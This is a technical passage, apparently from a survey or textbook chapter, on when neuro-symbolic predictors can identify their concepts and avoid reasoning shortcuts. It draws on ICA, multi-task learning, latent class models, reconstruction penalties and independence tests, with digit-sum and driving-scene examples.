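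Takemura and colleagues, who also leave out collapse, give an example with images of the digits 0 to 4, in which the model always reads the same digit in the same way. The training sums are 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The first two sums determine how the model reads 0 and 1. The other two allow it to read 2, 3 and 4 as (2, 3, 4), (3, 2, 3) or (4, 1, 2). The second reading assigns 3 to both 2 and 4, and the third assigns 1 to both 1 and 3. If no two digits may share a value, both shortcuts are ruled out in this example and only the correct reading remains.

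### Unknown mechanisms and learned rules

When the learner knows only a set of possible mechanisms, one mechanism can take the place of another. Ahuja and colleagues call this imitation. A model with the states T(z) and the mechanism m₂ fits data from m₁ if

T ∘ m₁ = m₂ ∘ T

Addition and multiplication can replace each other after a change of variables, because log(ab) = log a + log b. A model that may choose either operation can therefore learn the logarithms of the true quantities and add them where the true process multiplies.

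Joint reasoning shortcuts arise in much the same way, because a learned rule can undo any invertible change to the concepts. Ahuja and colleagues warn that imitators are easy to construct when the class of possible mechanisms is flexible, as with neural networks. Their imitators transform both the input and the output of the mechanism, whereas a learned rule's output must still match the observed labels.

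A theorem about affine mechanisms shows how much difference prior knowledge makes. Let

m(z) = Mz + b

where M is a d × d matrix and the offset b takes at least d + 1 different values over time. If the learner knows M and the offsets, it can recover the state except for a constant shift, under conditions on M, the offsets and the smoothness of T. If it knows only that the mechanism is affine and that b varies, it can recover the state only up to a linear map and a shift. Each learned variable may then mix all the true ones.

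Mechanisms can also include noise, in which case the learned state only has to produce the right distribution of next states, not the exact next state. *Indeterminacy in Generative Models* (2022) derives the corresponding condition from a more general theory by treating the noise as an additional latent variable. In one of Ahuja and colleagues' examples, the state changes at each step by independent random amounts drawn from a known, non-Gaussian distribution in the generalised Laplace family. The learner can then recover the factors up to their order, their signs and a constant shift.

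### Rules that only forbid combinations

Many rules don't mention a label. For example, in the full BDD-OIA driving task, the road is clear exactly when there is no obstacle. Such a rule specifies the support of the concepts, which is the set of combinations that can occur. Any concept map that sends every combination in the data to a permitted one is valid. Formally, this is a task in which all permitted combinations have the same label, so the method for counting valid maps still applies.

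The table gives the counts for two binary concepts, assuming every permitted combination occurs in the data. Two maps that agree on all of these combinations count as one.

| Rule | Permitted combinations | Valid maps | Invertible | Permutation and element-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 256 | 24 | 8 |
| Not both 1 | 3 | 27 | 6 | 2 |
| Exactly one 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Without labels, a model can always satisfy the rule by predicting the same permitted combination for every image, such as a clear road and no obstacle. If the training data has at least two different labels, a constant prediction gets some of them wrong. Rules about the support therefore need some other protection against collapse. Even with that protection, the last rule allows a model to confuse a clear road with an obstacle in every scene.

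A known support can be more useful in ICA. If two uniform sources fill a square, a linear map that preserves the square can only swap or reverse its coordinates. A learner who knows the support can therefore identify a linear mixture up to order and sign. Nonlinear mixing weakens this result, because a smooth map can bend the interior of the square while leaving its edges in place. An unrestricted concept extractor is similarly free to rearrange the permitted combinations in any way.

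Forbidding combinations of concepts can still determine which learned concept gets which name when the restrictions affect the concepts differently. Marconato and colleagues propose adding a rule to the driving task that red and green lights exclude each other. If a model swaps "pedestrian" and "red light", then in a scene with a pedestrian and a green light it predicts a red and a green light together, which the rule forbids. The rule prevents this swap only if such scenes occur in training. Even then, a model could satisfy the rule by not predicting the green light, since the label would still be "stop".

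Takemura and colleagues express knowledge as constraints on the assignment of concepts to a network's outputs. In their opening example, the four outputs n₀ to n₃ must each take a different value from 0 to 3, with n₀ + n₃ = 3 and n₁ + n₂ = 3. Eight assignments satisfy these constraints, because either pair can take the values 0 and 3, and the values within each pair can be swapped. Fixing n₁ at 1 determines n₂ but still allows n₀ and n₃ to swap values. According to the 2026 overview, He and Li proved in 2025 that a neuro-symbolic task is learnable if and only if its associated constraint problem has a unique solution.

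### Labels as partial labels

The label of a neuro-symbolic task can also be read as a partial label, a set of candidates that includes the correct answer. For example, the label 1 in the sum task leaves two candidates, (0, 1) and (1, 0). This describes the information in a deterministic label more accurately than the ICA model does, because the label rules out some concept vectors without favouring any of the rest, whereas an auxiliary variable in the exponential-family model changes how likely factor values are without excluding any.

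Theories of partial labels typically require that no wrong answer always appears alongside the right one, so that enough examples can rule out each wrong answer. A deterministic rule violates this condition for entire concept vectors. In the sum task, for example, (1, 0) is a candidate whenever (0, 1) is the true vector.

Using one network to read each digit separately can help. Under the sum, if an image of a 0 is paired with another 0, the label is 0, so both digits must be 0. If it is paired with a 1, the label is 1, and each digit could be 0 or 1. The wrong value is therefore possible only in some pairs. Under XOR, each digit could be 0 or 1 whatever its partner.

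Wang, Tsamoura and Roth turned this idea into a general condition in 2023, and the 2026 overview restates it. They assume that the same network reads each of k images. The rule is k-unambiguous if k copies of one value never have the same label as k copies of another. The sum and OR meet this condition because each gives (0, 0) and (1, 1) different labels. XOR does not, because it gives both pairs the label 0.

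The condition makes it possible to bound the concept error by the label error. A simple argument for pairs of binary digits shows how:

1. Let r be the probability that a random image shows a 1 and the network reads it as a 0.
2. If the two images in a pair are independent, the network makes this mistake on both with probability r².
3. The model then predicts the label of (0, 0) for a true (1, 1). Under the sum, it predicts 0 instead of 2.
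4. The label error R is therefore at least r², so r is at most √R.

The same argument applies to a 0 that the network classifies as a 1. If 1 per cent of labels are wrong, each kind of mistake can affect at most 10 per cent of images. For k images, the square root becomes a k-th root, so the guarantee weakens as k grows. Wang and his co-authors also proved that a finite sample is enough if the class of networks contains a perfect one and is not too complex. The required sample size grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε<sup>k</sup>, where ε is the permitted concept error. This guarantee depends on the shared network.

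Partial labels can also be much more informative for some concepts than for others. Marconato and colleagues give the example of two digits whose label is the larger of the two. The label 0 determines both digits, while 19 of the 100 pairs have the label 9. If all labels are equally common in training, 0 should be the easiest digit to learn. If the digits themselves are equally common and independent, only one pair in a hundred has the label 0, so Marconato and colleagues expect the network to learn 9 more easily than 0.

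## Several tasks and varied data as counterparts of environments

When one dataset is not enough to recover the factors, ICA researchers turn to data from other environments. Developers of a neuro-symbolic predictor can similarly train it on additional tasks that use the same concepts, or collect a wider range of scenes. Both can remove reasoning shortcuts, but they work for different reasons than new environments do in ICA.

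### How tasks combine

Suppose one concept extractor feeds several inference layers, each with its own rule and label. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues proved that a concept map is optimal for all these tasks together exactly when it is optimal for a single task whose rule is the conjunction of their rules.

The proof rests on the fact that the tasks do not compete. If each rule assigns one label to every concept vector, the best possible log-likelihood is 0 in each task, and the correct concepts reach it in all of them. The joint objective adds up these log-likelihoods, none of which can be positive, so the total is 0 only if each of them is 0. An optimal map α therefore satisfies

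βₜ(α(g)) = βₜ(g)

for every task t and every g in the support. A map that fails one task cannot make up for it in another. The result is the same as for one task with the joint label (β₁(g), …, β<sub>T</sub>(g)).

The theorem assumes that the tasks have the same distribution of concepts. It also helps if they use the same images. If each task's labelled images came from a different camera, an unrestricted extractor could recognise the camera and map images to concepts differently for each one.

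The following table shows three tasks on two binary concepts. The last one simply reports the first concept.

| (g₁, g₂) | OR | AND | First concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

OR alone leaves 27 valid maps. Adding AND gives (1, 1) its own joint label, so only (0, 1) and (1, 0) still share one. Each of these two can map to either, which leaves 2² = 4 maps. These are the same four as in the sum task, because the OR and AND labels add up to g₁ + g₂. The last task separates (0, 1) from (1, 0), so only the identity remains.

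A new task rules out no more maps if the existing labels already determine its label. For example, OR and XOR leave the same four maps as the sum task, and adding AND rules out none of them. A new environment in ICA can also be redundant, for example when the variances of both Gaussian factors change by the same amount.

### Choosing a second task

The 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues illustrates the choice of tasks with two training pairs, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, and a model that always reads the same digit in the same way. Ten readings of 4 and 5 add up to 9, and six readings of 3 and 2 add up to 5, so 60 combined readings fit the sums. The table shows how many remain with other labels.

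| Labels for each pair | Readings that fit |
|---|---|
| Sum | 60 |
| Sum, and whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| Sum and product | 4 |
| All three | 1 |

Marconato and colleagues point out that the comparison still allows shortcuts, such as reading 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 1, 4, 3 and 6. They recommend the product instead and state that only the correct reading then fits. However, addition and multiplication both ignore order, so on these two pairs alone a model could still swap 4 and 5, which the comparison would rule out.

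With other pairs, the sum and the product are enough. In a 2023 experiment, Marconato and colleagues used the pairs (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 3), whose products are 0, 0 and 3. Because the product of 1 and 3 is not 0, the model cannot read 1 as 0. It must then read 0 as 0, or the product of 0 and 1 would be wrong. The three sums then determine how it reads 1, 2 and 3.

They trained three kinds of predictor ten times each. The table gives the average F1 score for the concepts. F1 penalises both missed and false detections, and its maximum is 100.

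| Training labels | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Product | 37.6 | 76.1 | 78.1 |
| Both | 99.8 | 99.8 | 98.3 |

Not all the zeros in the first row are purely shortcuts, because DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks scored only about 68 on the sums, so they had not fitted the labels either. The Semantic Loss scored 99.5 on the sums.

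These models read each digit separately. An extractor that receives both digits at once could return them in the wrong order for only some pairs, without changing the sum or the product. If all 100 ordered pairs of digits occur, the sum alone leaves about 5 × 10⁷⁸ valid maps. Adding the product reduces this to 4⁴⁵, or about 10²⁷, because for each of the 45 pairs of different digits, the model can still swap the two orders or map both to the same one.

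### The separation condition

With an unrestricted extractor and full support, the labels of a single task identify the concepts only if each label follows from exactly one concept vector. For several tasks, each combination of labels must follow from exactly one concept vector.

This puts a lower bound on the number of tasks. With t binary tasks there are at most 2<sup>t</sup> joint labels, so separating |C| concept vectors requires

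2<sup>t</sup> ≥ |C|

Distinguishing all the vectors of k binary concepts requires at least k binary tasks. Two digits from 0 to 9 form 100 vectors and so require at least seven binary tasks, since six can distinguish at most 64.

Meeting the bound does not guarantee that the tasks separate all the vectors. OR and AND have four possible joint labels for four vectors, but OR = 0 with AND = 1 never occurs, so two vectors share a label. Using XOR and the first concept as the tasks separates all four.

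If some tasks are already given, the largest group of vectors with the same joint label determines how many more are needed. OR leaves a group of three, which one more binary task cannot fully separate, so any set of binary tasks that includes OR needs at least three tasks to separate all the vectors. XOR leaves two groups of two, and one more task can split both.

The bound is hard to meet in realistic settings. In the full BDD-OIA driving task, which has 21 binary concepts, Marconato and colleagues counted 280 combinations of the relevant concepts that mean "stop", 57 that rule out a left turn and 57 that rule out a right turn. If these can occur together freely, 280 × 57 × 57 = 909,720 concept vectors share the label "stop, no left turn, no right turn". Separating them would take at least 20 further yes-or-no labels per image, one fewer than annotating every concept.

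An additional task is therefore most useful when its labels are already available or cheap to collect. In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues treat constructing suitable tasks as an open problem. They suggest generating candidate rules automatically and counting the shortcuts each would leave, but expect this to be slow and to require the true concepts.

### Invertible maps need the same tasks

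Requiring the concept map to be invertible, for example by making the model reconstruct its input, reduces the number of solutions but not the number of tasks needed for exact recovery, because a model can still swap any two vectors that share a joint label while leaving the others unchanged. For the three tasks above, the number of invertible valid maps falls from 6 to 2 to 1.

ICA has a looser standard, which permits reordering the concepts and renaming their values. For two binary concepts, this standard requires fewer tasks. All four invertible maps under XOR meet it, so one task is enough.

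With three or more binary concepts, allowing the concepts to be reordered or reversed no longer relaxes the condition that the joint labels separate all the concept vectors. For three concepts, every reordering or reversal except the identity changes at least four of the eight vectors. Exchanging two vectors with the same joint label changes only those two, so it must mix the concepts.

### What an intervention adds

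Identifying k binary concepts requires at least k binary tasks, much as linear causal models require one perfect intervention per factor. But tasks and interventions provide different information. A new task adds a label to each scene, which can distinguish scenes that previously shared a label. An intervention changes how often different scenes occur but not how each scene is described. Causal representation learning benefits from this change because it compares the resulting distributions.

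Training a predictor only on labels involves no such comparison. Suppose pedestrians appear in a tenth of the scenes in one city and in half of the scenes in another. If all four combinations of pedestrians and red lights occur in both cities, adding data from the second city rules out none of the 27 valid maps for the OR task. A model that swaps the two concepts would predict red lights five times as often in the second city as in the first, and would still reach the minimum training loss.

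The developers could catch this error if they knew that the cities differ only in their pedestrians. They would then have to add a term to the training loss that compares the predicted concepts between cities.

### Sparse tasks with learned rules

Additional tasks separate concept vectors only because the tasks' rules are fixed. When the model learns the rules, more tasks can still prevent collapse, but Bortolotti and colleagues showed that the rules can adapt to any invertible change of the concepts. Multi-task learning with continuous factors faces the same difficulty, because the model also learns how each task depends on the factors.

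Suppose each task predicts a weighted sum of the factors, yₜ = wₜ · z, and the learner knows neither the weights nor the factors. For any invertible matrix A, the factors Az with the weights (A⁻¹)ᵀwₜ give the same predictions:

((A⁻¹)ᵀwₜ) · (Az) = wₜ · z

If there are enough tasks with different weights, the learner can recover the factors up to a linear map. More tasks of the same kind cannot remove this ambiguity.

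Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2023), in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, removed the ambiguity by assuming that each task depends on only a few factors. Let z₁ be the distance to the car ahead, z₂ the wetness of the road and z₃ the sharpness of the next bend. One task depends on z₁ and z₂, and another on z₂ and z₃. Now suppose a model replaces z₁ by the mixture ẑ₁ = z₁ + z₂. The first task becomes

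a z₁ + b z₂ = a ẑ₁ + (b − a) z₂

which still involves two factors, so sparsity gives the learner no reason to reject the mixture. A third task that depends on z₁ and z₃ does provide a reason:

c z₁ + d z₃ = c ẑ₁ − c z₂ + d z₃

With the true factors it needs two weights, but with the mixture it needs three.

Their theorem requires that, for every factor, the tasks that do not depend on it together cover all the other factors. The first two tasks in the example violate this condition because both depend on the wetness of the road, but adding the third satisfies it.

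Each group of factors also needs many tasks with different weights. If the only labels were z₁ + z₂, z₂ + z₃ and z₁ + z₃, a learner could treat these three sums as the factors. Each task would then need only one nonzero weight instead of the two it needs with the true factors. If the weights vary enough, and the learned weights are on average at least as sparse as the true ones, the learner recovers the factors up to order and scale.

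Fumero, Wenzel and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Sparse and Shared Feature Activations for Disentangled Representation Learning*, likewise assume that each task depends on an unknown subset of the factors. Their method encourages each task to use few features and different tasks to reuse the same ones. They tested it on six benchmarks in which real images or texts differ between training and testing.

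Sparsity could also help with joint reasoning shortcuts. Suppose there are two binary concepts and two tasks, with labels g₁ and g₂. If the model learns the rules without restriction, all 24 invertible concept maps fit. If each rule may depend on only one predicted concept, only the eight maps that swap or negate concepts remain. With OR, AND and XOR, however, a similar limit would remove no invertible maps, because each rule needs both concepts.

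### Missing combinations

If (1, 1) never occurs in the OR task, a valid map can send it to any of the four vectors. (0, 0) still has one option, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) still have three each, so the number of valid maps rises from 27 to 1 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 36.

| Task | All vectors occur | (1, 1) missing | Distinct readings of the training scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 27 | 36 | 9 |
| XOR | 16 | 32 | 8 |
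| Sum | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| OR, AND and first concept | 1 | 4 | 1 |

In the last column, maps that differ only on the missing vector count as one. Each reading of the training scenes can be extended to the missing vector, (1, 1), in four ways, three of which misread it. This is true even for the combination of tasks that otherwise identifies the concepts. In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues class maps that misread the missing vector as reasoning shortcuts, although a model with such a map may read every training scene correctly.

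The missing vector can be important. In a city where pedestrians cross only when the cars have a red light, no training image shows a pedestrian without a red light. The OR task again has 36 valid maps, and nine of them map a scene with a pedestrian and no red light to (0, 0), so the car drives on. A second city or a staged experiment could supply the missing scenes. Here an intervention does reduce the number of valid maps, because it adds a concept vector to the support.

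A single additional combination can sometimes determine many concepts at once. Marconato and colleagues designed a version of MNIST-Addition that pairs even digits only with even digits and odd digits only with odd ones. The even sums are 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8, and the odd sums are 1 + 5, 3 + 7, 1 + 9 and 3 + 9. If the same network reads every digit and reads 4 as a, then to get these sums right it must read 6 as 10 − a, 8 as 12 − a, 0 as a − 4 and 2 as a − 2. These are all valid digits only when a is between 4 and 9, so the even digits allow six readings. The odd digits also allow six, which makes 36 in total, though Marconato and colleagues count seven for each half, for a total of 49.

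Now add the pair (0, 1) with the sum 1. If the network reads 9 as b, it reads 1 as 10 − b, so the new sum requires

(a − 4) + (10 − b) = 1

and therefore b = a + 5. Since a is at least 4 and b at most 9, the only solution is a = 4 and b = 9, and the network must read all ten digits correctly.

### Support conditions and extrapolation

Some work in representation learning also places conditions on which combinations of factors occur. Wang and Jordan (2021), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, propose looking for features with independent support, which means that any values the features can take separately can also occur together. Unlike statistical independence, this condition allows the features to be correlated, so some combinations can be much more common than others.

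For two binary concepts that both vary, independent support means that all four vectors occur. If (1, 1) is missing, the true concepts do not have independent support, but a collapsed representation can. In the OR task, a model that maps both (0, 1) and (1, 0) to (0, 1) produces only (0, 0) and (0, 1). Its first concept is always 0 and its second can be 0 or 1, so every combination of these values occurs. Penalising dependent support would therefore favour the wrong concepts here.

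Other work makes assumptions about the images that allow some combinations to be missing. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, assume that an image is a sum of parts, each of which depends on a different factor or group of factors:

f(z₁, z₂) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂)

This determines what an unseen combination looks like. With two binary factors, for example,

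f(1, 1) = f(1, 0) + f(0, 1) − f(0, 0)

and all three images on the right can occur in training. In their illustration, two balls move up and down, and the training images never show both of them high. A model with an additive decoder, the network that turns factors into images, can still generate this scene.

They prove that such a model recovers continuous factors up to their order and a separate change of scale for each factor, if the parts are sufficiently nonlinear and the support is connected. The factors may depend on one another, and the support may have gaps like the one in the example. The theorem does not directly cover binary concepts, whose possible values are isolated points.

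For a concept extractor, the closest equivalent is reading each object separately. In the sum task without (1, 1), a network that reads both digits the same way must read 0 as 0, because 0 + 0 = 0, and 1 as 1, because 0 + 1 = 1. It will then also read a pair of 1s correctly, although no such pair occurred in training.

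## What the inputs themselves reveal about discrete concepts

In standard training, a neuro-symbolic predictor uses each image only to predict its label. If a driving model treats all "stop" scenes alike, the training loss does not penalize it for ignoring that the images fall into three visibly different kinds. ICA has no labels and relies entirely on how the observations are distributed. A learner can also use both the labels and the distribution of the observations.

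### Hidden classes in the data

Suppose two binary concepts generate each image together with continuous style factors, such as lighting and camera angle. The distribution of the images is then a mixture:

p(x) = Σ<sub>g</sub> p(g) · p(x | g)

Each concept vector g contributes one component, a cluster of images that share the same concepts but differ in style. The learner observes only the sum of these components, so it has to separate them and then work out how they correspond to the values of individual concepts.

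Statisticians study the splitting step in latent class models, in which a hidden category influences several observed variables that are independent within each category. For example, three unreliable sensors might each report whether a pedestrian is in the road. If their errors are independent, an engineer can estimate each sensor's error rates without knowing when a pedestrian was actually there. The model has seven unknowns: the frequency of pedestrians and, for each sensor, the probability of a positive report with and without a pedestrian. The frequencies of the eight combinations of reports add up to 1, so seven of them are independent. Two sensors would give only three independent frequencies, too few to determine the model's five unknowns.

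Allman, Matias and Rhodes showed in 2009 that latent class models with enough observed variables are identifiable up to relabelling, except at special parameter values. Having as many equations as unknowns would not be enough to prove this. According to *On the Identifiability of Finite Mixtures of Finite Product Measures* (2018), 2K − 1 variables are enough for K classes if each variable's distribution differs between every two classes, so three are enough for two classes. The labels remain ambiguous because swapping the names of two classes turns mostly reliable sensors into mostly wrong ones without changing the distribution of their reports.

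### From clusters to separate concepts

For images, which do not come with a set of independent sensors, *Learning Discrete Concepts in Latent Hierarchical Models* (Kong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) assumes that an invertible function f generates each image from discrete concepts g and continuous factors s, so that x = f(g, s). For a fixed g, the images form a continuous sheet as s varies. Because f is invertible, the sheets of different concept vectors never meet, however close they come. If the possible values of s also form one connected piece, each sheet is connected, and the learner can in principle determine which sheet an image belongs to.

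This identifies the whole concept vector up to an invertible relabelling. For two binary concepts, it leaves the 24 invertible maps out of 256 possible concept maps, and 16 of those 24 mix the concepts.

Kong and colleagues separate the concepts with a method that Kivva and co-authors introduced in *Learning latent causal graphs via mixture oracles* (2021). The original method assumes that the learner can already split a mixture into its components. It also requires that, for any two concepts, each affects some part of the observation that the other does not. For example, suppose the traffic light affects only the top half of each image and pedestrians affect only the bottom half. The images then form two clusters by their top halves, two by their bottom halves, and four by both together, so each of the four combines one top value with one bottom value. Only eight maps preserve this structure,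 and they do no more than swap the two concepts or reverse their values.

The method would fail for the colour and brightness of a single lamp, because both affect the same pixels, so their four combinations could just as well be the values of one concept. Kong and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring different latent variables to have different neighbours in the causal graph. They also require every combination of concept values to occur.

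Their theorem does not require the concepts to be independent. In one of their examples, a dog's eyes and fur are dependent because both depend on a higher-level concept, the dog's breed. To find such higher-level concepts, they tabulate how often the values of two groups of concepts occur together. The number of states a higher-level concept needs to explain the dependence is the smallest number of non-negative rank-1 tables that add up to this table. If one rank-1 table is enough, the two groups are independent.

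Kong and colleagues tested this on simulated data from nine causal graphs. Their method recovered the graphs with average F1 scores of 0.93 to 0.98. The 2021 method, which has no higher-level concepts, averaged 0.63 to 0.69.

Discrete variables can also help identify continuous ones. The identifiable variational autoencoder of Khemakhem and colleagues needs an observed auxiliary variable. *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (2022) replaces it with hidden discrete variables by assuming that the continuous factors follow a mixture of Gaussians. If the factors are independent within each component, the learner can recover them up to order, scale and a constant shift. It can then recover the number of discrete variables and how many values each has. Kong and colleagues note that this result, unlike theirs, assumes a specific parametric form for the generating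 process.

None of these methods can determine the concepts' names, but a knowledge base can supply some of them. Of the eight maps that remain for two binary concepts, the OR rule allows two, and the rule with two kinds of braking allows only the identity.

### The reconstruction penalty

In practice, the usual way to make a predictor use this information is to have it rebuild the input. In the version that Marconato and colleagues analysed in May 2023, the encoder outputs style variables z alongside the concepts c, and a second network, the decoder, tries to reproduce the image from both. Training adds the penalty

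R(x) = −E[log p(x | c, z)]

where the average is over the encoder's outputs for x. The penalty is low when the decoder gives the original image a high probability.

The style variables create a loophole. If z can contain anything, it can encode the pedestrian along with the lighting, and the decoder can then reproduce every image even if the predicted concepts never change. Marconato and colleagues therefore assume that the network separates concepts from style, so that c depends only on the true concepts and z only on the true style:

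p(c, z | g, s) = p(c | g) · p(z | s)

They assume a corresponding separation for the decoder. If f is also invertible, they prove that a deterministic concept map α minimises the penalty exactly when

α(g) ≠ α(g′)

for any two different concept vectors g and g′ in the support. Two images with the same style but different concepts have the same z, so the decoder can reproduce both only if α gives them different values of c.

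The penalty does not itself enforce the separation. Making z small leaves less room in it for concepts, but if z is too small, it cannot represent the style. The guarantee also does not cover concept vectors that are missing from training. If (1, 1) never occurs in the OR task, reconstruction reduces the nine distinct readings of the training scenes to six. Some of these still map a lone pedestrian to a pedestrian with a red light.

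Even with full support, many wrong maps can remain. In the task with three bits and their parity, Marconato and colleagues counted 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 valid maps. Requiring perfect reconstruction reduces this number to 4! × 4! = 576.

Reconstruction is also much harder for photographs than for digits. In a driving scene, the decoder has to reproduce the road, the buildings and the sky, although the concepts account for only a few of the pixels. In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues consider reconstruction impractical for such inputs, since the model may need bounding boxes or segmentation masks to isolate a pedestrian from the background. They suggest contrastive learning, which is easier to train. It trains the network to give altered versions of the same image the same concepts, and different images different ones. Contrastive learning also tends to prevent collapse, but has no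 formal guarantee of doing so.

### The OR task with independent concepts

Reconstruction uses the fact that the clusters differ, but not how common each one is. If the concepts are independent, these frequencies provide further information. For example, pedestrians might appear in 10 per cent of driving scenes and red lights in 30 per cent, independently of each other.

| Scene | (pedestrian, red light) | Label | Share of scenes |
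|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | go | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 |
| Pedestrian only | (1, 0) | stop | 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 |
| Red light only | (0, 1) | stop | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 |
| Both | (1, 1) | stop | 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 |

The labels alone leave 27 valid maps. If the learner also keeps the four clusters apart, each of the three stop clusters must get a different name from "pedestrian only", "red light only" and "both", which leaves 3! = 6 maps.

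Two binary concepts are independent exactly when

p(0, 0) · p(1, 1) = p(1, 0) · p(0, 1)

The "go" label fixes p(0, 0) at 0.63, so the learner can test each stop cluster as a candidate for "both".

| Share of the cluster read as "both" | 0.63 × this share | Product of the other two shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.0189 | 0.0189 |
| 0.07 | 0.0441 | 0.0081 |
| 0.27 | 0.1701 | 0.0021 |

Only the smallest cluster passes. The remaining names can be assigned to the other two clusters in either order, so two possible maps remain, the identity and the one that swaps the two concepts.

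The exchanged model predicts pedestrians in 30 per cent of scenes, so knowing that the true figure is 10 per cent is enough to rule it out, which leaves only the identity map. A single labelled image of a pedestrian without a red light would also rule it out, because a model must assign the same concepts to every image in that cluster. A labelled image with both a pedestrian and a red light would not help, because the two maps both assign it the correct concepts.

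The following table applies the same steps to the other tasks, with the same concept frequencies. Each column adds one assumption to those before it.

| Rule | Labels only | Distinct clusters | Independent concepts | First concept has frequency 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 256 | 24 | 8 | 2 |
| OR | 27 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| XOR | 16 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Sum | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The first row shows that clusters and independence can separate the concepts without any labels. The OR rule then excludes the maps that reverse a concept. Independence removes no maps under XOR or the sum, because the invertible maps that fit these rules do not mix the concepts. In the parity task with three independent bits, independence would reduce the 576 remaining maps to 24, unless the three frequencies were specially related.

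Independence cannot replace the requirement that the clusters stay distinct. Without that requirement, four of the 27 maps for the OR task produce independent concepts: the identity, the exchange, and two maps that assign the same reason to every stop. One of these last two, for example, predicts a red light at every stop and never predicts a pedestrian. In both, one concept never varies, so it is independent of the other.

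### Fewer labelled examples

Without independence, one labelled example is not enough for the OR task. In March 2023, Marconato and colleagues derived how many maps remain when the training data include concept labels for some of the vectors. If M vectors share a task label and ν of them have labelled examples, that task label contributes a factor of

M<sup>M − ν</sup> without reconstruction, or (M − ν)! with it

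Labelling one kind of stop scene therefore leaves nine maps, or two with reconstruction. With reconstruction, labelling two kinds determines the third.

Marconato and colleagues point out that the concept supervision needed to rule out every shortcut grows linearly with the number of concept combinations. The number of combinations doubles with each added binary concept, so 21 binary concepts have about two million.

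If independence has already narrowed the ambiguity to swapping concepts and flipping their values, far fewer labelled images are enough. Each concept then needs only its own pattern of 0s and 1s across those images, and no two patterns may be the same after flipping every 0 and 1 in one of them. Six images allow 2⁵ = 32 such patterns, so six well-chosen images could in principle determine all 21 concepts even without task labels. This calculation assumes perfectly separated clusters and exact frequencies, which no real driving dataset provides.

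Prototype-based grounding also relies on clusters to get more information from a few concept labels. It compares each image with the average representation of a few labelled examples of each concept. According to the 2026 overview, Andolfi and Giunchiglia showed in 2025 that one labelled prototype per concept can reduce the number of deterministic shortcuts as much as full concept supervision, if the concepts form separable clusters.

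### Overlapping clusters and correlated concepts

The clusters may overlap. If a lorry hides the pavement in some images, a scene with only a red light can look the same as one with both a red light and a pedestrian. No reconstruction penalty can then distinguish the two scenes, because the image does not show the difference.

The images may also form too many clusters. If a fleet films only at noon and at midnight, there are eight clusters, and a learner without concept labels has no way to identify the gap between day and night as style. It might encode day versus night as a concept and the pedestrians in the style variables. Kong and colleagues exclude this by requiring connected style factors, and footage from dusk could fill the gap.

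The independence test rules out fewer maps when a concept is present in exactly half of the scenes. If red lights appeared in 50 per cent of scenes instead of 30, the shares would be 0.45, 0.05, 0.45 and 0.05. Either of the two small clusters could then be labelled "both", and four maps would pass. If pedestrians also appeared in half of the scenes, all four clusters would be equally common and all six maps would pass. Equally common clusters are the discrete counterpart of the round Gaussian cloud, which also looks the same after its factors are mixed.

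Correlated concepts are more dangerous because the test can select a wrong map with high confidence. Suppose pedestrians mostly cross when cars have a red light, so the shares of the stop scenes are as follows:

| Scene | True share | Reading that passes the independence test |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian only | 0.03 | both |
| Red light only | 0.27 | pedestrian only or red light only |
| Both | 0.07 | the other of these two |

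The four clusters have the same sizes as before, so the test again selects the smallest one as "both". But here that cluster contains the scenes with a pedestrian and no red light. Both remaining maps are wrong, and one of them labels a scene with a pedestrian and a red light as a red light alone, so an ambulance using these concepts in an emergency would drive on despite the pedestrian.

Detecting the mistake requires evidence beyond the frequencies alone. If the light and the pedestrians affect different parts of the image, the method Kong and colleagues use separates them even though they are correlated. Knowing how often each concept occurs would also make the independence assumption unnecessary. In the original example, only the identity gives pedestrians a frequency of 0.07 + 0.03 = 0.10 and red lights a frequency of 0.27 + 0.03 = 0.30.

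Known frequencies cannot distinguish two equally common concepts under the OR rule, and frequencies taken from city statistics may not match those in the scenes that a particular fleet records.

### Independence across scenes and within one prediction

The test above concerns independence across the population of scenes:

p(g₁, g₂) = p(g₁) · p(g₂)

This is a claim about the world, for instance that pedestrians are no more common at red lights than elsewhere. Many neuro-symbolic predictors make a different assumption about their own output for a single image:

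p(c₁, c₂ | x) = p(c₁ | x) · p(c₂ | x)

Developers choose this design, which DeepProbLog also uses, because it makes inference efficient. An extractor that assigns probability 1 to a single combination of concept values for each image always satisfies the second equation.

The design therefore cannot replace the independence test. The map described earlier reports a pedestrian whenever there is exactly one reason to stop, and a red light whenever there is a pedestrian. With the original frequencies, it reports pedestrians in 34 per cent of scenes, red lights in 10 per cent and both in 7 per cent. If the reported concepts were independent, both would appear in only 3.4 per cent. The map fails the test across scenes, but an extractor can implement it with full certainty and still treat the concepts as independent within each image.

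The design also limits how a model can represent uncertainty. Suppose the data narrow the OR task down to the identity and the exchange but don't favour either. For an image with only a pedestrian, the model should give (1, 0) and (0, 1) a probability of ½ each, since both mean "stop". If it treats the concepts as independent given the image, it can only give each concept a probability of ½, which gives (0, 0), and therefore "go", a probability of ¼. Training penalises this and pushes the model towards certainty about at least one of the concepts, although the data do not justify it.

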